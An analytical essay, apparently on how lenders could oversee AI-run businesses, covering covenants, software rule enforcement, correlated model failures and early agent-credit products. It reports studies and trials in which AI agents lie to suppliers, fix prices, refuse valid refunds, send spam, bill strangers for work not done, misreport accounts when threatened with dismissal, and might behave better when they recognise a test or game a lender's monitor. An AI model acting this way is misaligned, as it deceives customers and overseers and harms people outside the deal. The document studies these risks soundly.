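If a borrower owes $10,000 against collateral worth $15,000 and the threshold is 80 percent, the health factor is 1.2. If the collateral falls to $12,000, the factor drops to 0.96. Once it is below 1, outsiders compete to repay some of the debt in exchange for collateral. This works because the collateral has a market price and the program already controls it. A shop's stock and customer relationships have no such price, and the program does not control them. The test also would not measure how the shop treats people.

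### Who decides and who bears the loss

Slow reporting would matter less if the agent feared what would happen when the report arrived, as a human manager might.

Pearson's "incidence problem" is the gap between what makes a decision and what the law holds accountable for it. An agent is essentially a script that repeatedly calls a language model. The same script can call several models, and the same model can work with different instructions and memories. If a lender demands early repayment and the shop's company loses everything, the model still runs in thousands of other businesses, and someone can start the script again elsewhere. The loss falls on the company and its owner, neither of which made the decision.

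*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents without assets could pledge their reputation as collateral, so that a default would damage it. But under the same proposal an agent can create its own identity when it starts up. A lender should put little value on a reputation that a borrower can abandon and replace so easily.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) argues more broadly that the usual ways to control someone who acts on another's behalf (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on AI agents.

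Incentives depend on self-interest, but an agent doesn't necessarily value money, freedom or its reputation. Developers could perhaps build agents that care about their own money, but those agents would have a conflict of interest with their owners. Kolt adds that the problem is often competence rather than motive. For instance, when Luna forgot its own lateness policy at Andon Market, the threat of a penalty would have done little to help it remember.

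Monitoring is difficult because agents can act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and their choices can be hard to interpret. Even a lender with full information may struggle to judge whether an agent is running an online store well. The lender could use other AI agents as monitors, but these can fail in the same ways. Monitoring also identifies problems without stopping them, so someone still has to step in.

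Kolt accepts that agents have some advantages here, since they can record their activities automatically and researchers can run experiments on them that they couldn't run on people. The argument applies less to a lender than to an employer who wants the job done well, because a lender can refuse to fund a $40,000 purchase of heaters without understanding why the agent wants to make it.

A limit on access to money works even if the agent is greedy, confused or indifferent to loss, which is the best reply to both Pearson and Kolt. Ye and Tan reason similarly that punishing an agent that exists for only one task achieves little, so software outside the agent should halt it instead.

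They tested such limits on 70 programming problems. One group of agents could use up to 50,000 tokens (the units of text by which AI providers usually charge) and make three attempts. The other had no token limit and could make six attempts. The limited agents used 90 percent fewer tokens on average and solved 52.9 percent of the problems, compared with 60.0 percent for the others. Chance could explain that difference, but a test of this size could also have missed a real loss of quality. The limited agents were also told their budgets, so some of the reduction in tokens may have come from telling them to be economical.

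An agent can exceed such limits because the software measures a model call's usage only after the call has finished. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. A lender that could afford to lose $1,000 might therefore set the limit at about $700.

### Rules that software enforces

A spending limit reduces how much an agent can lose, but an agent running a shop can cheat customers without spending anything. In 2026, computer scientists tested software that enforces rules about an agent's other actions too.

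*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that sits between an agent and the functions it uses to act, such as one that issues refunds. A rule might require approval before any refund and limit the amount to $42. ContrAgent turns the rule into a formal test and applies it before each action. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks it and gives the reason.

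Researchers compared ContrAgent with other safeguards on simulated customer service tasks in seven fields, including banking, hotels and online sales. The agent was supposed to complete some of the tasks and refuse the others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second AI model judging each action | 24% | 98% |
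| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. A lender that doesn't choose its borrower's model would value that consistency. However, the tasks came with clear written procedures, which many business decisions lack. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

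ContrAgent did less well when the harm involved no forbidden action. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails, ContrAgent cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 47.7 to 11.1 percent. Across all the models tested, 82 percent of the attacks it missed involved no malicious use of a tool, and some worked entirely through the agent's written reply. An agent that lies to a customer about a product's safety would be similarly hard to catch, because the lie appears in an ordinary message.

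Xiao and colleagues also checked 4,464 recorded customer service runs against the companies' written policies. Depending on the field, the model Claude 3.7 got the right result in all four attempts on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, but on every one of those tasks it broke a rule at least once. Nearly all its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn. That seems harmless, so the finding exaggerates the misconduct. Still, a test of results reveals little about how an agent achieved them, and financial covenants have the same weakness.

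A lender might want to enforce a term that requires judgment, such as "treat customers honestly". *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that an AI judge could decide whether an agent has met terms that ordinary software can't evaluate. The second AI model in Xiao and colleagues' comparison did something similar, and it blocked so much that the agent completed only 24 percent of its permitted tasks. A better judge might block fewer permitted tasks, but a lender would need to test it before letting it stop a business from operating.

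*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a different approach, in which the parties agree on conditions that must always hold and the agent must supply a mathematical proof that each action will preserve them. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before it carries out the action. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent is arranging a family's trip under a contract that limits spending to €2,000 and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission. No valid proof exists for that booking, so the Airlock blocks it without needing to detect the agent's motive.

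Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the conditions hold even if the agent is malicious, as long as the system's assumptions about its tools and the outside world are correct. This answers much of Kolt's argument, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's goals or on whether anyone can interpret its reasoning. Nobody has tested whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough to run a business.

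A perfectly enforced contract can also contain the wrong terms. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. They also warn that an agreement may serve its parties while harming others. A shop and its lender could use an Airlock to guarantee every loan payment without including any condition about product safety. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly explains that smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, can enforce a spending limit but don't make the agent trustworthy.

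Some automatic terms would protect customers directly. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a system in which an agent's fee stays in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job, and the agent's side can forfeit collateral for failures such as an unauthorized transfer. Similarly, a customer's payment to an AI-run shop could stay in escrow until the goods arrive. The shop's lender might not welcome this, because the shop can't use money in escrow to repay the loan.

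### When the same borrower behaves differently

A lender approves a loan after studying how the business operates. If the owner then replaces the AI model, rewrites its instructions or connects it to new tools, the business keeps its name, registration and debts but may treat customers and handle money quite differently.

*ToolContractGate* (2026) addresses a small version of this problem. A tool's permissions and effects may change after an operator approves it by name, so the approval doesn't establish that later requests fit what the operator agreed to. The paper's software therefore checks requests against an approved specification and uses a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, to detect alterations. The software can't detect a change in a tool's behavior if everything declared about the tool stays the same.

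AI models present the same difficulty if a provider updates a model without changing its name. An agent may also change itself. According to Pearson, OpenClaw agents have a "soul" file that governs their behavior, and the default version includes a reminder to tell the user if the agent changes the file. A covenant that relied on the owner to report changes could miss both kinds of change.

A lender could define a "material change" partly by what the owner alters and partly by how the agent behaves. For example:

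- The shop needs consent before it changes its model, raises the agent's spending permissions, or adds a tool that can move money or contact customers.
- It also needs consent to change the instructions on refunds, product safety or record-keeping.
- It may install an urgent security fix immediately but must report it within a day.
- Each month the lender gives the agent 200 new test cases, such as requests for refunds. If the share that the agent handles correctly falls by more than five percentage points from its level at the start of the loan, a material change has occurred, whatever the cause.

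The five-point margin allows for chance. If an agent handles 95 percent of cases correctly, two tests of 200 cases will typically differ by about two points even if the agent hasn't changed. A drop of more than five points deserves attention, but the lender should repeat the test before acting, because an agent will occasionally fail one by bad luck. The cases should also look like ordinary customer requests, because an agent that recognizes a test might behave better than usual.

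The lender must also know that the agent it tested is the one acting for the shop. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current technical systems can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each agent to an identified person or company, checking its actions against its legal terms as it acts, and making its authority revocable. This would make a material-change covenant easier to enforce, but they list empirical validation as an open question.

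### Taking over a business made of software

If the shop defaults, the lender may want to keep it running under new management. It would need control of several things at once.

| What the lender takes over | What it needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and payment accounts | Agreements with the bank and payment processor | The processor holds money back to cover refunds |
| Web domain and marketplace account | Passwords and the companies' cooperation | The marketplace doesn't allow transfers |
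| Supplier contracts and lease | Consent from the other parties | Suppliers want their unpaid bills settled first |
| Model access | An account with the compute provider | The provider has closed the old account or withdrawn the model |
| Prompts, memory and records | A complete and recent copy | They work badly with a different model, or the owner keeps a copy |

Software is awkward collateral because people can copy it. A borrower loses a delivery van when the lender repossesses it, but may keep a copy of the agent's prompts (its written instructions) after handing them over. A buyer would pay little for prompts that a competitor already has. The prompts may also be worth little without the customer records and the model they were written for, and privacy law may restrict what the lender can do with those records.

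The lender would also have to act quickly, because an online shop that ignores its orders for a month may have no customers left, whereas a factory can stand idle that long and still be worth something. An independent custodian could hold up-to-date passwords and copies of the software, and the lender could rehearse a takeover.

Someone then has to run the shop. If a human manager costs $5,000 a month and needs two months to sell or close it, the total is $10,000, a fifth of a $50,000 loan, so a lender would often do better to write off the debt. A standby firm that charged $120,000 a year to cover 100 such loans would cost $1,200 a year per loan. The lender would still have to consider its own liability once it was in control.

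Using another AI agent to monitor the business would be cheaper, but it should run on a different model from the one that runs the business. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 tests in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the cases where either failed. The first agent may have passed some failures on with its work, but the link between the agents' failures was significantly weaker when the second agent used a different model.

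### Stopping the wrong business

Automatic enforcement can also punish a business that has done nothing wrong, and frequent testing increases the risk. Suppose an automatic test wrongly fails a healthy shop once in every 1,000 checks. With quarterly tests, about 0.4 percent of healthy shops would suffer a false alarm each year. With daily tests, if the errors are independent, the figure is:

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31 percent

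A false alarm could be tolerable if it only delayed a payment, but not if it closed the shop. When Xiao and colleagues applied ContrAgent's rules to safe customer service runs from 23 models, the false alarm rate was below 1 percent for 19 of them and reached 4.5 percent for the worst. At a rate of 1 percent, the rules would mistakenly block a case every two or three days in a shop that handled 40 cases a day. A person could easily review that many, but a loan agreement that treated each one as a default would be unworkable.

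A wrongful shutdown also hurts people outside the loan agreement, since customers may not receive goods they have paid for and employees may miss their wages. The lender could instead first refuse new credit and block unusual purchases, then have a person review the case within a day. Wages, refunds and product recalls should continue during the review. Continuing them costs the lender some cash, so it may need a legal or commercial reason to agree.

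### Many borrowers with the same model

In Diamond's theory, a bank protects its savers by spreading their money over many loans. This protection is much weaker if the borrowers tend to fail together.

Shops with different owners and products could fail together if they all used the same AI model. A faulty update might make every one of them buy too much stock or mishandle refunds on the same morning. The lender's draw stops would then cut off credit to all of them at once, and a standby firm that could manage two or three failed shops might have to take on forty.

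Studies of forecasting give some idea of how similar AI errors are. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between agents' errors was about 0.68 when they used the same model and 0.40 when they used different ones. If N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, then:

effective number of independent agents = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

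Ten agents with the same model were therefore worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten with different models about 2.2.

Loan defaults should be much less correlated than this, because they also depend on each shop's products, location and owner. But with many loans, even a weak correlation matters. If ρ is 0.05, 100 loans spread the lender's risk only about as well as 17 independent ones.

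A lender could limit how much it lends to businesses that use any one model. Suppose a bad update causes half the borrowers using a model to default, and the lender loses 60 percent of what those defaulting borrowers owe. If every borrower uses the model, the lender loses 30 percent of its total lending. If borrowers using the model account for 20 percent of its lending, it loses 6 percent.

Such a limit would be less effective if different models made the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some of the answers may have been in the training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. If that pattern continues,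 a lender may get less protection from spreading its loans across businesses run by the best models, although those models should also fail less often.

Counting providers or model families may also overstate how different a group of models is, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Bhardwaj et al., 2026). In that paper's tests, changing both the vendor and the model didn't reduce joint failures significantly more than changing the model alone. A lender would learn more by giving its borrowers' agents the same difficult cases and recording which agents failed together.

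The lender's software needs the same check. If the lender reads its borrowers' records with the same model they use, it could overlook the same dangerous product at every shop it finances.

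## Whether debt makes a borrower more careful or more reckless

A loan changes a borrower's incentives even if the lender never enforces a covenant. Jensen argued that having to make payments keeps managers from wasting money. But owners with large debts can gain from gambles that a debt-free owner would refuse, and they have less reason to pay for improvements that mainly benefit the lender.

### When the lender bears the loss

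Suppose an AI agent runs a shop that has $40,000 in cash and owes its lender $50,000 next month. If the agent does nothing, the lender takes the cash and the owner gets nothing. The agent could instead spend the cash on Christmas stock, which has a 30 percent chance of selling for $80,000 and a 70 percent chance of selling for $10,000. The table shows what each party can expect.

| | Do nothing | Buy the stock |
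|---|---|---|
| Lender | $40,000 | $22,000 |
| Owner | $0 | $9,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $31,000 |

Buying the stock loses $9,000 on average, but the owner keeps $30,000 if it sells well and loses nothing if it doesn't. Economists call this risk shifting, and Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the classic account in 1976. The temptation is strongest near default. If the shop had another $60,000 in assets, the owner would bear the whole expected loss and would not buy the stock.

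Debt can also discourage good investments, a problem known as debt overhang. Suppose the shop has assets of $45,000 and a debt of $50,000, and the owner could put in $2,000 to fix a fault in the heaters it sells. The repair would add $5,000 to the value of the shop's assets, but the lender would collect the entire gain, so the owner has no financial reason to pay for it. The heaters then stay faulty, which is worse for the people who buy them than for the owner or the lender.

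An AI agent keeps no profit for itself, so its choice in both cases depends largely on its instructions. An agent that maximizes what the owner ends up with would buy the Christmas stock, while one that maximizes the total value of the business would not. A lender might therefore want to read the agent's stated goal before lending.

### Injuries, recalls and late flights

Safety work is easy to cut when loan payments are due, because it costs money now and its benefits come later. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rose with a company's debt. Rates also rose when cash flow suddenly fell and dropped when it suddenly improved. The injury figures came from a yearly survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to Carrier Management (2016).

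Debt and injuries might be linked simply because companies in dangerous trades borrow more. *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), an earlier draft, dealt with this by following the same workplaces over time, which removes lasting differences between, say, a sawmill and an office. It also found that sudden changes in cash flow affected injuries most at companies with heavy debts. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that companies short of cash often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims".

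Debt also seems to hurt customers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt or a higher risk of default were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Bad management could cause both large debts and faulty products, so Kini and colleagues also studied two events that cut cash flow across whole industries, which no single company could have caused. A struggling company might delay a recall to save money, so recalls may understate debt's effect on product safety.

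Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, studied mishandled baggage and late flights at US airlines and concluded that financial trouble made service worse. To reach that conclusion, they had to account for the fact that bad service can also cause financial trouble by driving passengers away.

Pressure from lenders may make a borrower less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety got worse when lenders gained power after a covenant violation, and attributes the decline to cost cutting. Karolyi and Sedunov, by contrast, found that operating problems became less likely after a violation. Both results could be right if lenders pay attention to failures that are expensive for the company and overlook ordinary injuries, which cost it little.

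### Safer investments near default

The best-known evidence against risk shifting comes from the oil and gas industry, where an outsider can tell a risky project from a safe one. Exploratory wells are nearly six times as likely to be unproductive as development wells. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied companies that drilled 12,574 exploratory wells, of which 3,326 failed. The theory predicts that companies will take more risk on exploration as their debts grow. Gilje used changes in debt that the companies had not chosen, and found that companies took less risk as they approached financial distress.

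The companies that cut risk most had bank loans, debt due soon and tight financial covenants. Gilje concludes that the type of debt and its covenants help prevent risk shifting. However, other studies have found settings in which distressed companies take more risk.

*Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020), a study of individual projects at 69 oil and gas companies, found that debt also distorted the timing of drilling. Heavily indebted companies completed wells early, especially before renegotiating their loans, even though waiting would have made the wells more valuable. They probably did so because a finished well is better collateral. An AI-run shop could similarly rush a new product to market just before a covenant test, without waiting for the safety results.

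The drilling studies and the safety studies can be partly reconciled. A failed well costs the lender money, while an injured worker or a lost suitcase usually doesn't, so a company under pressure from its bank could cut both exploration and maintenance. This suggests that debt can make a borrower more careful with its lender's money but less careful with other people's safety, though that is an inference, because no study here measured both in the same companies. The recall evidence is probably the most relevant to an AI-run shop, which may have few employees but can still sell dangerous goods.

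### Agents told to make money

Tests of AI-run businesses show how agents behave without a lender. The best-known series comes from Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than 10 consecutive days. The agent is told to maximize profit, with its final bank balance as the only measure of success.

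Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) covers six solo runs by each model, plus four "arena" games in which the three competed at the same location. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure available or had clearly made it up. The table adds two earlier models for comparison.

| Model | Average final balance in solo runs | Reported conduct |
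|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price fixing about 30 times |

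In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 had also made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

The most profitable model never lied, so an agent can do well in this test without being dishonest. But a lender who saw only the bank balances would have learned little about how the models behaved, because GPT-6 Sol finished within $1,100 of GPT-6 Astra and both would have looked like excellent borrowers.

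In an arena game from July, described in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), AI agents could report misconduct by emailing "management", which always replied that it might or might not act and never did. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a drink, then immediately sold at $2.14. When Opus 5 matched that price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty. A lender that collected reports but always waived breaches would be supervising its borrowers' agents in much the same way.

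Conduct also changes between versions of a model, and not always for the better. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, describes a model that still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and no longer lied about paying refunds. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 had formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 then joined cartels in every arena game, while Opus 5.5 did not join any. These changes strengthen the case for a covenant on switching models, even when the owner expects an improvement.

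### Trials with real money

In a real business, an agent can also harm customers and strangers. An early example was Project Vend, in which Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in its office. Claudius struggled at first, and Anthropic thought it probably lacked the right tools. For the second phase, Anthropic tried to improve the shop's performance by adding better web access and another agent as chief executive. Project Vend didn't test the effect of debt.

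Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a trial in which an agent had $350, a working phone app and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." After 24 hours, the agent had lied, sent spam and gained five users but no revenue.

For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and the company canceled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. None of the seven models earned anything.

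A lender would have had reason to worry about those invoices. Some lenders advance money against what customers owe a company, and Qwen's invoices would have looked like $12,000 of collateral until someone called the supposed customers. The spam would have threatened repayment much less, at least until an email provider closed the account.

Andon Labs published a similar trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on December 5, 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. This time there were rules, including a ban on contacting strangers and a requirement to make refunds easy. The 15 businesses made 12 sales between them, and all of them lost money, $2,742 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, at $89 per business, without selling anything.

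The ban ruled out the kind of spam that Bottleneck Labs had seen, so it worked somewhat like a conduct covenant. But the two trials used different models, and nobody ran the same businesses with and without the rules, so the results can't show how much the rules changed the agents' behavior.

### Agents under financial pressure

Several 2026 experiments put agents under pressure, usually by threatening to replace them. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to earn upvotes by choosing which internet memes to post. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or presented an invented claim about a public figure as fact. In one version the agents faced little pressure, and in the other they had to earn enough to avoid elimination.

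All ten models chose harmful memes more often under the threat, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 percent. Sakib and colleagues found that the elimination rule caused most of the increase, rather than the reward or the threatening language. The agents changed their behavior from the first round, before they had suffered any losses, and having a post removed did not deter them.

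Returns fell under pressure for six of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's fell by more than four-fifths. Like the shop that gambles on Christmas stock, the agents took a risky option in the hope of a large reward. But posting memes is very different from running a shop, and newer models have replaced most of those tested.

These results complicate the idea that an agent won't care about losing its position, because a threat of replacement can evidently change what an agent does. Here, though, it made the agent behave worse. In a further test, three models that advised a client instead of investing for themselves chose harmful memes 9.1 points more often on average, so an agent can put money ahead of other people even with no stake of its own.

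The threat of dismissal may also affect what agents report. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) gave models the job of financial manager and warned them that repeated losses would lead to dismissal. All four models in the case study reported the accounts correctly in two profitable years, but misconduct appeared in the three loss-making years that followed. Lenders need accurate figures most in those years, which is another reason to get account data directly from the bank.

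A shortage of goods may affect an AI agent's conduct more than a fall in sales does. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analyzed 2,583 emails between agents in 20 year-long arena runs with 13 models. They classified 12.6 percent as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims but also for manipulation, threats or price fixing. When an agent was low on stock, the odds that its email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high, which would raise the average rate from 12.6 to about 19 percent. Falling revenue had no detectable effect.

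Li and colleagues don't claim that low stock caused the dishonesty. If it did, a cash sweep could make an AI-run shop less honest by leaving it too little money to restock. A lender could reduce this risk by letting the shop keep enough cash for its usual orders.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of debt. Its seller agents received a prompt describing higher platform fees, a price war or a debt crisis. They traded either in a market with only reputation scores or in one that also had warranties. With warranties, deception almost disappeared under the fee and debt prompts, and sellers' profits were higher. Under the price-war prompt, warranties made little difference to deception. These results are encouraging for terms that protect customers directly, but the debt crisis existed only in the prompt, and the agents had no lender to repay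 or negotiate with.

A profit goal does not always lead to misconduct. In the main runs of *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade, agents aimed only to maximize net income, and none of them messaged its direct rival. The difference from Vending-Bench could come from the market, the models or the instructions. Any experiment on debt therefore needs a debt-free version of the same business for comparison.

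### An experiment with a loan

Nobody seems to have tested a loan covenant on an AI agent. A useful experiment could adapt a vending simulation by running the same business in four versions, each starting with $5,000:

| Version | Source of the $5,000 | Monthly payment | Conduct terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debt | Owner | None | None |
| Owner withdrawals | Owner | $400 to the owner | None |
| Debt | $500 from the owner, $4,500 loan | $400 to the lender | None |
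| Debt with conduct terms | $500 from the owner, $4,500 loan | $400 to the lender | Pay valid refunds, stop selling recalled goods, report complaints |

A loan payment takes cash out of the business, and missing it can lead to default. The version with withdrawals helps separate these two effects. If agents behaved equally badly with withdrawals and with debt, the shortage of cash would be the likely cause. If they behaved worse only with debt, the threat of default would be a better explanation.

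In every version, the agent would be told to maximize what the owner has left at the end of the year after any debts, an amount that could not fall below zero. Halfway through the year, sales would fall far enough to bring the indebted shops close to default. The agent would then be able to buy stock with a poor average return but a small chance of a large profit, which would test for risk shifting. It would also learn that a popular snack contained nuts not listed on the label. Withdrawing the snack would cost money, and the customers it harmed would never contact the shop, so no refunds or complaints would reveal the problem.

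The researchers should score repayment and harm separately. Repayment is the share of the loan that the lender gets back. Harm would include valid refunds the agent refused, recalled snacks it sold and lies that could be confirmed from the simulator's records. A combined score could make a shop that repaid its whole loan but made customers ill look average.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) offers a simple way to compare rule-breaking with and without pressure:

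ratio = (1 − violation rate under pressure) ÷ (1 − violation rate without pressure)

If agents broke the rules in 10 percent of runs without debt and 28 percent of runs with debt, the ratio of compliance rates would be 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.8. A ratio below 1 means pressure made violations more common.

If the conduct terms reduced harm without affecting repayment, lenders could adopt them at little cost. If they also reduced repayment, lenders would have a financial reason to leave them out, and customers would need the law to require them. In half of the runs with conduct terms, the simulated lender should enforce the terms after every breach, and in the other half it should only acknowledge reports. Comparing the two halves would show whether the wording alone has any effect.

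Six runs per model would be far too few. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of harmful runs from 40 to 60 percent, the researchers would need about 100 runs of each version. At the September prices in Andon Labs' comparison, 400 runs would cost about $42,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $324,000 with GPT-6 Astra. They should test at least these two models because one lied to suppliers and the other didn't, so debt might affect them differently.

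## Which AI-run businesses would borrow, and from whom

Lenders can oversee only the businesses that borrow from them. A few companies and programmers began offering credit to AI agents in 2026, mostly with a person responsible for the debt. Many AI-run businesses would never need such credit, and some would avoid any lender that asked questions.

### The first credit for agents

Aave is a cryptocurrency lending system that runs as programs on a blockchain. Depositors put assets into shared pools, and borrowers draw from the pools against collateral. Agent Credit is free software that lets an agent borrow from Aave against a person's deposit. It launched on February 9, according to Product Hunt's *Agent Credit* (2026).

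ClawHub's *Agent Credit* documentation describes a person who deposits $10,000 of cryptocurrency and could borrow $8,000 against it. That person might let an AI agent borrow up to 500 USDC, digital tokens worth about a dollar each. The agent receives the tokens, but the person owes the debt.

Aave's programs enforce the 500 USDC limit. The software's other safeguards, such as a default cap of $1,000 per transaction, run in scripts on the agent's side. The agent has instructions never to bypass them, which suggests that it could. A security scan on ClawHub, a catalog of add-ons for OpenClaw agents, rated the software "suspicious", partly because the agent holds a key that lets it borrow on its own. The scan's advice was to start with a limit of $50 to $100.

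The software has no terms about how the agent treats other people. Aave's early guide, *Credit Delegation*, describes a separate legal agreement between the depositor and the borrower, which could include such terms. But an owner who lends to their own agent would have nobody else to sign it with.

ClawCredit, from the payments company t54, involves much closer monitoring. It is open by invitation and pays only for online services that use x402, a protocol that lets programs pay automatically. t54 pays the service directly, so the agent never holds the money. To register, the agent must submit the code that makes its main decisions, along with its prompts and transcripts. It shares its reasoning whenever it asks for a payment, and t54 approves or rejects each request. The instructions don't mention collateral. A person has to repay the debt through a website, and the agent is told not to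 try.

t54 is the closest existing example of the lender that the favorable view describes, which reads an agent's records before releasing money. However, t54 uses the records to judge creditworthiness, and its instructions include no promises about outsiders. Fuller records also bring higher credit limits, so an agent could learn to write the kind of reasoning that t54 rewards. The monitoring also raises privacy concerns. ClawHub's May security review, *Claw Credit by t54* (2026), warned about the collection of prompts and transcripts and advised users to require approval before the agent spends any credit.

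t54 has since built another check, which HKU SPACE's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes. Software scores the service an agent wants to pay and blocks the payment if the score is too low, whatever the agent decides. This protects the payer from dishonest sellers, but it wouldn't protect customers if the agent were the dishonest seller.

In spring 2026, Bank of Bots announced what it called "the world's first loan issued to and autonomously managed by an AI agent". FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026) reported that the agent applied for the loan, signed with its own cryptographic key and received USDC in its own wallet. Its human operator had passed an identity check. The company didn't disclose the amount, interest rate or collateral, or explain who would pay if the agent defaulted. The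 last omission matters because existing US law can't hold an agent responsible for its wallet's transactions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). The agent's signature is therefore useful to a lender only if it binds a person or a company.

"World's first" is Bank of Bots' own description, as The Paypers' *Bank of Bots emerges from stealth with financial infrastructure for AI agents* shows, and Agent Credit had already called itself "the first credit line for agents" in February. Bank of Bots' instructions for agents cover payments, spending limits and a trust score, but include no command for taking out or repaying a loan. The company may have arranged its first loan by hand, but there is little sign that it lends regularly.

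The trust score runs from 0 to 100. An agent's spending limits can rise by half if it scores 80 or more, and can fall by 40 percent if it scores below 45. The score depends on payments and repayment history, so an agent that paid its bills while cheating its customers could still score well.

Clawloan, a smaller project, goes further. According to its *Agent Documentation*, agents can borrow for up to seven days with no collateral and no human approval, at 2 to 8 percent a year. These loans seem unlikely to be profitable. At 8 percent, a $100 loan earns about 15 cents in a week, so the lender would lose money if more than about one borrower in 650 failed to repay, and an agent that can create a new identity has little reason to repay its first loan.

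| Credit | Who agrees to it | What secures it | Person behind it | Terms about harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Credit | A person sets the limit and the agent borrows | The person's cryptocurrency | Yes, the person owes the debt | None |
| ClawCredit | t54 approves each payment the agent requests | No collateral mentioned | Yes, a person makes the repayments | None in its instructions |
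| Bank of Bots | The agent signs | Not disclosed | An operator passed an identity check, but may not owe the debt | None announced |
| Clawloan | The agent borrows alone | Nothing | Apparently nobody | None in its documentation |

### Lending without watching the borrower

*The Agent Economy* points out that an agent with no assets could not get an ordinary loan against collateral. Agent Credit avoids this by using a person's assets as collateral, which also leaves the lender almost no reason to monitor the agent.

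In the ClawHub example, $10,000 of collateral supports a debt of $500. If the liquidation threshold is 80 percent, then:

health factor = 10,000 × 0.8 ÷ 500 = 16

Nobody can seize the collateral until this figure drops below 1, which would require its value to fall below $625, a loss of about 94 percent. Until then, the lenders are safe whether the agent buys stock, loses everything or defrauds its customers, so they don't need to know who the agent is or what it sells.

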